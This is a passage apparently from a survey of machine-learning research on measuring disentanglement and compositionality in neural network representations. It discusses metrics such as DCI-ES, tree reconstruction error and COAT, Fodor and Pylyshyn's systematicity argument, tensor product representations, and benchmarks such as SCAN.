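Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, add two scores to DCI. Size is S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of units. Explicitness, E, measures how powerful a probe has to be before it can use the information in a code. The evaluator trains probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plots their prediction loss. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest loss the code allows. Then

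E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the loss of a simple guess and ℓ* is the best possible loss. E is 1 if the weakest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows.

The rotated square has D = C = 0 but I = E = 1, so the new score distinguishes a harmless rotation from a code that is hard to read. If the weakest probe is linear, I = E = 1 means the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. A constant code also gets E = 1, because no probe can improve on the weakest one, so E needs to be read alongside I.

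Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. With neural-network probes, a β-VAE scored much higher than an ordinary variational autoencoder on disentanglement, D (0.46 against 0.15), but about the same on explicitness, E (0.74 against 0.71). Larger codes tended to have higher E, which rose from 0.74 for an autoencoder with five units to 0.93 for one with 500. This is partly because a linear probe on 500 units has more weights to adjust, an advantage that readers can see when the size score, S, is also reported.

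With linear probes, E correlated at 0.96 with average performance on 14 further tasks across 30 codes, while D and C correlated much more weakly. Each task was to predict either a weighted sum of the known factors or whether a factor was above its median. A code should do well on such tasks if simple probes can read the factors from it, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on the factors in complicated ways.

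### How far the scores agree

Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of penalty strength and code size on each of two image datasets, then ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores gave roughly opposite orders. Two researchers using different scores could therefore choose different models from the same set, even though the scores are meant to measure the same property. Carbonneau and colleagues also describe a comparison of six scores by Locatello and colleagues, in which five agreed on simple drawn shapes but only mildly on more realistic images.

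Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of probe. On the robot-arm photographs, the raw pixels had a D of 0.22 with a neural-network probe and 0.84 with a random forest. The β-VAE had only 0.39 with the random forest, so the raw pixels scored far above a method designed for disentanglement. This is a serious problem for Carbonneau and colleagues, who recommended DCI with random forests as the best all-round choice. They had good reason to distrust the main alternative, lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero. With lasso, D and C were above 0.3 for pure noise, because the few weights that survived by chance looked like clean links between units and factors.

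Scores with the same name can also differ in their settings. For the FactorVAE score, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses batches of 64 and excludes units with very low variance, while *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the test by varying one factor and looking for the unit that changes most, and reports that the resulting score agrees more closely with visual judgements. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) finds lower MIG scores with noisy samples from the encoder than with its mean output.

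Recent work often reports several scores together. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.83 for DCI disentanglement, 0.92 for FactorVAE and 0.22 for MIG, for an image model trained on 3dshapes with ten seeds. A reader who saw only one of these scores could think the model nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on which.

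### What to report, and the need for labels

An evaluator should first say which kind of code counts as a success. If any linear mixture of the factors is acceptable, R² or the pair I and E is suitable. If each factor should have its own unit, D and C are more relevant, but I is also needed to reveal missing factors. None of these scores tests for interactions between factors, which requires a transfer test such as CCGP.

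Carbonneau and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement, reporting its spread, and giving separate scores for each property and each factor, since an average can hide a factor the network fails to encode. Joshi and colleagues also recommend including a random-code baseline and stating how the factors depend on one another. The number of units, the number of inputs, the type of probe and any binning also belong in the report, because each can change the result.

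All of these scores need the true factor values. Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that works without them, since unsupervised methods are most useful where labels are missing. Without such a score, researchers usually changed one unit at a time and looked at the resulting images, which is slow and subjective.

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, instead use models that process both images and text. Such a model lists the factors that vary across a set of videos, such as hair colour or lighting, and the possible values of each. It can also judge whether swapping part of the code between two videos changes only the intended factor. This removes much of the manual work, but the score now depends on which factors the model lists. A code that separates a different, equally valid set of factors could still get a low score.

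## Compositionality: what it means for a vector to have parts

Compositionality concerns how a code combines parts such as shape and colour, which disentanglement keeps separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the usual principle for language, that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine what it means. The principle also applies outside language. On road signs, a red circle with a diagonal bar contributes much the same meaning to "no left turn" as to "no trucks".

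For networks, Andreas writes the principle as an equation,

f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b),

where f is the encoder, x_a and x_b are the parts of the input x, and * is an operation that combines two vectors into one. A code for coloured shapes is compositional if combining a vector for "red" with a vector for "square" gives the vector for a red square.

### A principle that almost any code satisfies

The equation does not restrict the operation. Suppose a network assigns a random vector to each of 100 phrases. We can define * as a table that lists the result for each combination, such as "red" with "square" or "red" with "circle". A table is a function, so the equation holds exactly, even though the vector for "red square" does not help to predict the vector for "red circle". Andreas proves that some such operation exists whenever no two inputs have the same breakdown into parts.

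Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a stronger result for language. Take any assignment of meanings m(s) to expressions s, however irregular. There is always a second assignment μ for which

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s.t is the expression s followed by the expression t. The first equation makes μ compositional, and the second recovers the original meanings. The trick is that each new meaning μ(s) is a list of pairs. One pair links s to its original meaning, and the others link the new meaning of each possible next expression to the new meaning of the combination. The list for "high" has one entry for "wall" and another for "seas", so even the idiom "high seas" becomes compositional.

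The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these lists may not be meanings at all. The principle forbids only one thing, which is for two expressions with the same structure and synonymous parts to differ in meaning. The lists make this impossible because each one contains the expression it belongs to, so "sofa" and "couch" have different lists, and no two expressions are synonymous. Westerståhl (1998) and others criticized Zadrozny's conclusion, and Lappin and Zadrozny later replied in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*.

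Zadrozny's own remedy is to allow only certain combining rules, and numerals show that this restriction matters. If we build a numeral by adding a digit at the end, its value is 10 times the old value plus the new digit, which is a polynomial. When we add the digit at the front instead, no polynomial in the two values gives the new value, because "5" and "05" both have the value 5, but putting a 7 in front turns them into 75 and 705.

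Requiring the rule to be computable excludes very little, because a computer can look things up in a table. Requiring it to be quick to compute also excludes too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Crypto-English, which is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" have exchanged meanings. Its rule is hardly more difficult to compute than the rule for English, but the words in "Elephants are grey" plainly don't determine a meaning about Caesar.

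### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that networks lack compositional representations comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted links. The argument has five premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
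2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. Someone who memorised a phrase book could know one of the two sentences without the other, but native speakers never do.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have representations with the same parts in different arrangements.
4. Each part contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms show what happens otherwise: knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.
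5. Representations in connectionist networks have no parts in this sense. A link between two nodes means only that one affects the other, and the presence of a node for one thought implies nothing about which other nodes exist.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts. They accept that a network could implement a system of symbols, much as transistors implement a program. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that, in that case, they consider the network's internal states irrelevant to psychology.

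The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that systematic understanding does not by itself entail compositionality. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that compositional symbols do not guarantee systematic thought either. For example, a programmer could give a machine symbols for John, Mary and "loves" but write its rules so that it never forms "Mary loves John". Fodor and McLaughlin had complained that connectionism is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks, but a theory that posits only compositional symbols also allows both kinds of system.

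Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to be systematic. They found that it performed poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training. This result is about the network's behavior, while the two replies below address the fifth premise, which is about what a network's representations can contain.

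### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two ways for a representation to have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole literally contains its parts, as the formula "P&Q" contains "P". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them from it.

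Van Gelder's example uses Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as whole numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears as a digit in 1944, but anyone can recover both by counting how many times 2 and 3 divide it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn require a structured representation to literally contain its parts, and van Gelder objects that they treat every representation that doesn't as unstructured. One network of the time stored a whole sequence of items in a single activation pattern. It could recover the items in order, even though no part of the pattern corresponded to any single item. Sequences with similar grammar also tended to have nearby patterns, so later processing could in principle respond to their structure. Van Gelder concedes that researchers had barely begun to build such processing, and that the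 best argument for symbols might be that nobody would succeed in building it.

Recoverability is a weak requirement when there are few wholes. In the running example, shape and colour determine each representation and can be recovered from it at any k, so functional compositionality does not distinguish the flat square from the tetrahedron.

### Binding red to colour and square to shape

Smolensky (1987) had already described a functionally compositional code for networks, the tensor product representation, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) develops it. The code describes each object as a set of roles, such as colour and shape, and fillers, such as red and square. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the code multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, then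 adds the results for all the roles to represent the whole object.

Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024) give a small example in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*. The role vectors are (1, 0) for shape and (1, 1) for colour. The filler vectors are (1, 2, 3) for red and (0, 0, 1) for square.

| | Red bound to colour | Square bound to shape | Sum |
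|---|---|---|---|
| Filler times the role's first number | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 4) |
| Filler times the role's second number | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3) |

The representation of a red square is therefore (1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3). To read out the shape, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the shape role and 0 with the colour role. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. It tells us to take the first block of three numbers once and subtract the second block:

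(1, 2, 4) − (1, 2, 3) = (0, 0, 1),

which is the vector for "square". For colour, the corresponding vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second block, (1, 2, 3), or "red".

Such readout vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A role vector can't always serve as its own readout vector. Reading colour with its role vector, (1, 1), adds the two blocks and gives (2, 4, 7), which is twice "red" plus "square". This interference disappears if the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, as *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) assumes for a network component that binds and unbinds fillers in this way.

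Tensor products only partly answer the fifth premise. They show that a vector can have recoverable parts that contribute the same thing in every whole, but they don't show that networks learn such vectors without help. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can also reply that a network with this code merely implements a symbol system.

### Order, binding and nesting

Roles let a code represent things that a list of separate factors cannot, such as order. If a code adds the vectors for the words in a sentence, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same representation. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. If we leave out the verb, the first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0).

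A set of features can also fail to record which properties belong to which objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a code that represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as a set of features: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same features, so the code represents both sentences identically. The code could add a feature for "agent who loves Mary", but then it would need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

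The binding problem also affects the best disentangled code in the running example, the flat square (k = 0). Suppose a network represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects. A red square and a blue circle then give (1, 1, 0) + (−1, −1, 0) = (0, 0, 0). A blue square and a red circle also give (0, 0, 0), so the two scenes have the same representation. With k = 1, the sums are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). The interaction term makes the code for a single object less abstract, but here it preserves which colour goes with which shape.

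Tensor products solve the problem without an interaction term by giving each object a role, such as "left" or "right", whose filler is the object's whole representation. Suppose the objects are represented by the flat square, left is (1, 0) and right is (0, 1). A red square on the left and a blue circle on the right then give (1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0). Exchanging their colours gives (1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0).

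In Smolensky's method, a filler can itself be a tensor product, so structures can be nested to any depth. For example, "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" has one clause in the role of cause and another in the role of effect, each with its own agent and patient. Each level of nesting makes the representation longer, by a factor of ten if every role vector has ten numbers.

### Disentangled codes as a special case

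A code that is disentangled in the unit or block sense is a tensor product with simple roles. Sun and colleagues prove that if each role vector has a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, the tensor product places the fillers side by side. In their example, changing the colour role from (1, 1) to (0, 1) turns the red square's representation into (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3). The first three numbers now depend only on shape and the last three only on colour.

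With the original roles, the first block is (1, 2, 4), which mixes the two factors, so the code fails the unit or block definition. It still satisfies the symmetry definition because each factor has its own subspace. Changing the colour adds the same three numbers to both blocks, and changing the shape affects only the first block. The flat square is also a tensor product, where the role vectors are a and b and each filler is a single number, +1 or −1.

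Exact tensor products can't accommodate idioms, whose meanings don't come from their parts. Sun and colleagues therefore propose soft tensor products, which are vectors within a small distance ε of an exact one. In the running example, each point is at distance k from the corresponding corner of the flat square. With ε = 0.2, the code with k = 0.1 counts as a soft tensor product, but the code with k = 0.5 doesn't. The researchers train an encoder to produce vectors close to exact tensor products, which is easier than producing exact ones. They also train it on pairs of images that differ in known factors, because closeness alone wouldn't ensure that the roles match the real factors.

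### Two definitions that restrict the combining rule

Smolensky's method fixes the combining rule in advance. To test whether a trained network's representation is compositional, a researcher must either choose a rule and measure how well it fits, or penalise complicated rules.

Andreas takes the first approach with a score called tree reconstruction error, or TRE. The researcher supplies each input's breakdown into parts, and the procedure is then:

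1. Choose a combining operation, such as addition, and a measure of distance between vectors.
2. Give every basic part, such as "red" or "square", an adjustable vector.
3. Combine these vectors according to each input's breakdown, and adjust them until the results are as close as possible to the network's actual representations.
4. Report the distance that remains, either for each input or averaged over all of them.

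An error of zero means f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b) holds exactly for the chosen operation. In the running example, with addition and squared distance, the best fit is the flat square and the error is k². If the operation can also multiply the shape and colour coordinates and place the product along n, the error is zero for every k. A TRE score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the operation.

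Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, take the second approach, and they don't require anyone to supply the parts. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They assume that the shortest program for a set of representations Z first describes each one by a "sentence" of discrete symbols, and then turns the sentences into vectors. Compositionality is the ratio

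C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = (language + sentences + function + corrections) / (function + corrections).

Here W is the set of sentences, and K(Z|W) is the length of the program still needed when W is given. Each word in the fraction stands for the length of one part of the program. The language part gives a probability for each possible sentence, which allows the sentences to be stored compactly. The function part specifies f, which turns a sentence into a vector, and the corrections fix f's errors.

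For the ratio to be high, the representations must be able to express a lot, which makes the numerator large. Sentences of reusable symbols must also describe them accurately, which keeps the corrections short, and f must be simple, which excludes long tables. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the ratio also explains why modular rules and symmetries make a code more compositional, since both let a shorter program specify f.

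The two definitions give different results for a constant code, which represents every input by the same vector. Its TRE under addition is zero, because every part can have half of that vector. Its ratio is about 1, the minimum, because the sentences have no differences between inputs to encode. The results can also differ when the researcher supplies parts that the code doesn't use. For example, a code might add one vector for shape and another for "match", the factor that groups red squares with blue circles. Its TRE is high if the researcher supplies shape and colour as the parts, but its ratio is the same as the flat square's, because the shortest program can use symbols for shape and match.

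### A table, a sum and a red herring

Pairing each of ten colour words with each of ten nouns gives 100 phrases. One code stores a separate random vector for each phrase. A second adds a vector for the colour to a vector for the noun. A third uses the same sums as the second, except that "red herring" has its own unrelated vector because the idiom means a misleading clue.

The ratio assumes that each stored vector takes 160 bits, that the data contain 1,000 phrases, each equally likely to be any of 100, and that no corrections are needed. Naming one phrase out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the sentences take about 6,640 bits. The calculation ignores the small number of bits needed to describe the language and the addition rule. For TRE, the combining operation is addition, the random vectors have an average squared length of 1, and the idiom's vector is at a squared distance of 1 from where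 addition would put it.

| Code | Average TRE | Bits to specify f | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two vectors | 0 | 3,200 | 3.1 |
| Sum, with one idiom | 0.008 | 3,370 | 3.0 |
| Memorised table | 0.81 | 16,000 | 1.4 |

Both measures rank the codes in the intuitive order. The memorised table needs 100 stored vectors, while the sum needs 20. This gap grows quickly with phrase length, because a table of whole phrases needs Vᴹ entries for M-word phrases from a vocabulary of V words, while a rule that combines separate words can need as few as V.

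A single idiom barely changes either average, which fits the view that English is largely compositional despite its idioms. TRE can also locate the idiom, since the error for "red herring" is 0.66, compared with 0.008 for phrases that share a word with it and 0.0001 for the rest. The errors for ordinary phrases aren't zero because the fit shifts the vectors for "red" and "herring" slightly towards the idiom.

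Researchers have to estimate the ratio with compression methods because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. The ratio also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 phrases instead of 1,000, the sentences take 100 times as many bits but the memorised table stays the same size, so the table's ratio rises from 1.4 to about 43. That is far above the 3.1 for the additive code on the smaller dataset, so ratios are comparable only between codes measured on the same number of inputs.

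## Tests for compositional structure inside a network

Reconstruction error and the complexity ratio measure how a network's codes are built, but most experiments on compositionality have looked only at a network's answers. Correct answers on held-out combinations show that the network has some method that works for them, but not which method. A test of the activations or weights can show that the network builds its codes from reusable parts. But it usually covers only the parts and the combining rule that the researcher thought to look for, and it may not show that the rest of the network uses them.

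### SCAN and the held-out design

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an early and influential test of behaviour. A network reads a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" and must output the matching actions, here two left turns, a jump and three walks. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer. A learner that works out what each word contributes can interpret commands it has never seen.

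Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, five times each. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right, and even 4% of the commands were enough for about 93%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". Even a training set with only 2% of the commands contained every shorter command that was joined to another in the test set, eight times on average.

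The networks did much worse on commands that needed more actions than any in training. The best network, trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions, got 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 to 48. Telling it the correct number of actions raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. In another split, the training set included every command for the other verbs but only the single-word command for "jump". The networks failed badly on commands such as "jump twice", although they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice".

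It isn't clear what that last failure proves. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised biases in the training set. "Jump" never took a modifier there, so a network that learned that it never takes one would fit the data perfectly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), withheld combinations such as "jump around right" but showed each word in other combinations. Recurrent networks generalised considerably better on these splits, but still not systematically.

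These results come from small networks trained from scratch on SCAN, and they provide little evidence about today's large language models. A large language model has seen "jump" in many contexts before it is given a SCAN command, so the "jump" split withholds almost nothing from it. A fair test requires researchers to control all of the network's training data, which is easiest when they train the network themselves.

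### Five properties under one name

SCAN's splits test two different abilities, and Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, distinguish five. SCAN's vocabulary can illustrate most of them:

- **Systematicity** is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, as in the "jump" split.
- **Productivity** is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training.
- **Localism** concerns whether the network works out a part independently of its surroundings. If it does, "jump twice" contributes the same actions alone as in "jump twice and walk".
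- **Substitutivity** means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the output unchanged.
- **Overgeneralisation** means applying a rule to an exception, as when a child says "goed".

The last property is unusual because a wrong answer counts as evidence for compositionality. A network that at first gives the regular answer for an irregular input must have learned the rule, because we would not expect that mistake from a network that memorised each input separately.

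Hupkes and colleagues tested a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer on an artificial language. According to the summary in Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2026), *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, none of the three achieved systematicity or productivity, though the transformer did best.

### How much the test shares with the training data

Even in tests of systematicity, scores depend on how many combinations the researcher withholds. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, measure this with a number c, the fewest factors a test input may share with the closest training input.

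Suppose the running example includes size as a third factor. At c = 2, only small blue squares need to be missing from training. Training still includes large blue squares, so the network could store "blue square" as a single item and pass the test by combining it with "small". At c = 1, the training set contains no blue squares, no small squares and no small blue objects. The closest training inputs to a small blue square share only one factor with it, so a network that stores pairs of factors as single items can't pass.

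Earlier studies used different values of c, which made their results hard to compare. To test at c = 1, Camposampiero and colleagues remove the chosen region for every pair of factors at once, so each network needs only one training run. Withholding one pair at a time would require training a new network for each pair.

The researchers trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image datasets and counted an answer as correct only if every factor was right. Almost all models were perfect on familiar combinations, and none could properly handle factor values missing from training. On new combinations of familiar values, accuracy mostly rose with c. On 3dshapes and a set of simple drawn shapes, most models scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more but struggled at c = 1. Models pretrained on a large photo collection generally did worse than models trained from scratch.

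Networks with a separate subnetwork for each factor beat the best ordinary architecture by about 21 percentage points on average, but had up to seven times as many parameters as the network they were based on. Separating only the first layer improved a standard network by about 23 points and added at most 16% to its size. None of these designs guarantees that the factors are fully separate inside the network, so that separation has to be tested directly.

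### Reconstruction error in trained networks

Andreas applied tree reconstruction error to several kinds of trained network, including one that had learned vectors for words and two-word phrases from 250 million words of news text. With addition as the combining rule, phrases that people rated as less compositional tended to have larger errors, though the correlation was modest (absolute value 0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest.

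A second network learned visual concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background" from two example images. During training, its error began low, rose and then fell. It began low because the representations encoded little at that stage, much as a constant code has an error of zero. Over ten training runs, the error correlated at 0.70 with an estimate of how much information the representations contained about the inputs.

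The third experiment compared how compositional a network's code was with how well the network performed. One network, the speaker, received two objects with two attributes each and sent a short string of characters to a second network, the listener, which had to name the attributes. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs and withheld a third of the possible object pairs from each. Codes with lower reconstruction error had a smaller gap between training and test reward (a correlation of 0.50). But they also tended to earn less reward overall (a correlation of 0.57), largely because many speakers with low error sent the same message whatever the input.

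Low error was not necessary for good generalisation either. Two of the learned codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 but almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

### Comparing distances

Topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby introduced in 2006, needs no combining rule. For every pair of inputs, the researcher measures the distance between the inputs, for example by counting the factors in which they differ, and the distance between their codes. The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances.

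The running example shows that this test is weak. At both k = 0 and k = 0.5, the codes of inputs that differ in one factor are all the same distance apart, and those of inputs that differ in both are further apart, so the correlation is exactly 1. At k = 1, all the distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. For k above 1, the correlation is −1. The score therefore doesn't detect the interaction term until the term is large enough to make all the distances equal.

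Andreas proves a limited connection between the two measures. If no input has a reconstruction error above ε, then with suitably scaled distances, the distance between two codes can exceed the distance between their inputs by at most 2ε. But the codes can be much closer together than their inputs. For example, a code that represents arithmetic expressions by their results gives "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" the same vector, although the expressions have different parts.

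### Arithmetic on scenes

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, test whether adding the same objects to different scenes always shifts the representation in the same way. Scene B is scene A with, say, two blue cubes added, and scene D is scene C with the same cubes added in the same places. If the representation is additive, then

z_B − z_A + z_C = z_D,

so the four vectors form a parallelogram. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two sides of this equation, divided by the average distance when a random scene replaces D. A looser version uses the angle between the two shifts. In the running example, the corresponding test changes a circle to a square in red and in blue, and the parallelogram fails to close by 4k.

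A network could pass by ignoring most of the scene, so Xie and colleagues also use near-miss versions of D, in which an object is missing, is different or has one wrong attribute. The network gets a score only if the equation fits the true D better than the near miss significantly more than half the time. A constant code fails because it is the same for both.

The raw image is the most revealing control because pixels are already close to additive when objects don't overlap: subtracting and adding their values produces almost exactly the right picture. Xie and colleagues therefore used 1,600 tests in which objects partly hid one another and included the result of the pixel arithmetic among the near misses.

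The networks were trained on computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. Slot attention and IODINE divide their representations into slots, blocks of numbers each meant to describe one object. The table gives scores as percentages, with the mean and standard error over five runs for the trained networks.

| Representation | Distance score | Angle score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, little overlap | 97.2 | 73.2 |
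| Raw pixels, strong overlap | 75.5 | 36.3 |
| Slot attention | 48.6 ± 14.1 | 21.5 ± 10.7 |
| Slot attention, duplicate slots removed | 60.7 ± 15.6 | 31.2 ± 8.0 |
| Slot attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 77.1 ± 0.7 | 43.1 ± 0.8 |
| IODINE | 47.5 ± 0.3 | 16.3 ± 0.3 |
| MoCo v2 (no slots) | Failed near-miss test | 14.1 ± 1.3 |
| Autoencoder and β-TC-VAE (no slots) | Failed near-miss test | Failed near-miss test |

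Slot attention scored 95.5% on the usual test, which measures how well a model outlines each object. But it often assigned two slots to one object, and slots that contributed nothing to the picture still held varying content. It did slightly better than the pixels only after the researchers corrected both problems. They needed the network's decoder to find the slots that contributed nothing, so anyone using the representation without the decoder would not get this benefit.

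COAT does not require each object to have its own block. To check this, Xie and colleagues scored a plain list of every object's attributes and a random invertible linear mixture of that list. Both got 100%.

### Why extracted concept vectors may not add up

In the tests described so far, the researcher already knows the parts. When the parts are unlabelled, researchers often extract concept vectors automatically from a network's representations. Stein, Naik and colleagues found in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) that such vectors can each pick out the right inputs but fail to combine. For example, one standard method found directions in CLIP for white birds and for small birds, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

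The flat square (k = 0) shows how this can happen. Suppose the extracted vectors, in coordinates along a and b, are (0.9, 1) for "red" and (1, −0.9) for "square". The table gives each input's dot product with these vectors.

| Input | "Red" | "Square" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Blue square | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Red circle | 0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Blue circle | −1.9 | −0.1 | −2.0 |

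With a threshold at zero, each vector classifies its own concept perfectly. But their sum barely distinguishes a red square from a blue one, because the colour parts of the two vectors almost cancel.

Stein and colleagues averaged CLIP's representations of all red objects, all spheres and so on to get a reference vector for each concept. Vectors for a colour and a shape were roughly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.19, while vectors for two colours had cosines near −0.5. No existing method enforced both parts of this pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, makes even the vectors for red and blue perpendicular, and the other methods don't require colour and shape vectors to be perpendicular.

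Their remedy, compositional concept extraction, finds all the concepts for one attribute together:

1. Choose a small subspace and sort the representations into clusters within it. The cluster centres are the candidate concepts, such as red, green and blue.
2. Adjust the subspace so that the clusters become tighter and better separated, then sort again, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Subtract this subspace from every representation and start again for the next attribute.

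The subtraction makes concepts from different attributes perpendicular, but it can't rule out the two faulty vectors above because they are already perpendicular. The clustering rules them out, since the four inputs are spread out along the faulty "red" vector but form two tight groups along b.

Stein and colleagues compared the methods using CLIP on coloured shapes and birds, and the language model Llama 2 on true or false statements. Similarity is the average cosine with the labelled averages. The combination score measures how accurately a linear model predicts a combination from its two concepts, where 1 is perfect.

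| Vectors | Similarity: shapes, birds, statements | Combination score: shapes, birds, statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | – | 1.00, 0.81, 0.63 |
| Compositional concept extraction | 0.99, 0.77, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.65, 0.55 |
| K-means clustering | 0.73, 0.72, 0.65 | 0.83, 0.65, 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.58, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.66, 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.57, 0.45, 0.46 |

The new method recovers individual concepts best on all three datasets, and almost perfectly for the coloured shapes. But for birds and statements, its combination scores are no better than those of simpler methods. Even the labelled averages combine imperfectly on these two datasets, so part of the failure may come from the representations rather than the extraction. The user must also specify how many attributes to find and how many concepts each one has.

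### Removing one subroutine

Besides additive codes, a network can have parts in its weights, where each part is a group of weights that carries out one step of a task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for such parts in *Break It Down*. In one of their tasks, the network sees four images of two shapes each and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately, or match each image to a stored template for both at once.

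The test has four steps:

1. Train a network until it performs the whole task almost perfectly, then freeze its weights.
2. Search for a small set of weights that can detect "inside" when all the other weights are set to zero.
3. Test this subnetwork on cases where the odd image breaks only the "inside" rule, and on cases where it breaks only the "touching" rule. A modular subnetwork should do better on the "inside" cases.
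4. Put the other weights back and remove the subnetwork. The remaining network should now do worse on the "inside" cases than on the "touching" ones.

Lepori and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, on three such tasks, and a small BERT language model on two tasks about grammatical agreement. They trained three networks for each task and usually found the expected pattern. In all 16 combinations of network and subroutine, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine, but removing it had a statistically significant effect in only eight. In one ResNet-50 task, the network seemed to compute "touching" in a compact subnetwork and the number of shapes more diffusely.

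Removal is essential because a successful search alone proves little. In the control, the same search also found subnetworks that performed one subroutine in networks with random weights, which had never learned the task, but removing those subnetworks did not produce the pattern expected of a modular network. Three of the six ResNet-50 results did not differ significantly from the random networks' results. The comparison slightly favours the trained networks, because the researchers chose the search settings that gave the most modular-looking results in those networks, then reused them for the random ones.

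BERT's subnetworks were more consistently modular when the model had been pretrained on general text, but pretraining brought no clear benefit for image models. The method finds only subroutines that the researcher specifies in advance, and it doesn't show whether the network reuses them elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues describe earlier work in which subnetworks for one part of the SCAN benchmark often failed on other parts.

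### Right answers without the expected parts, and the reverse

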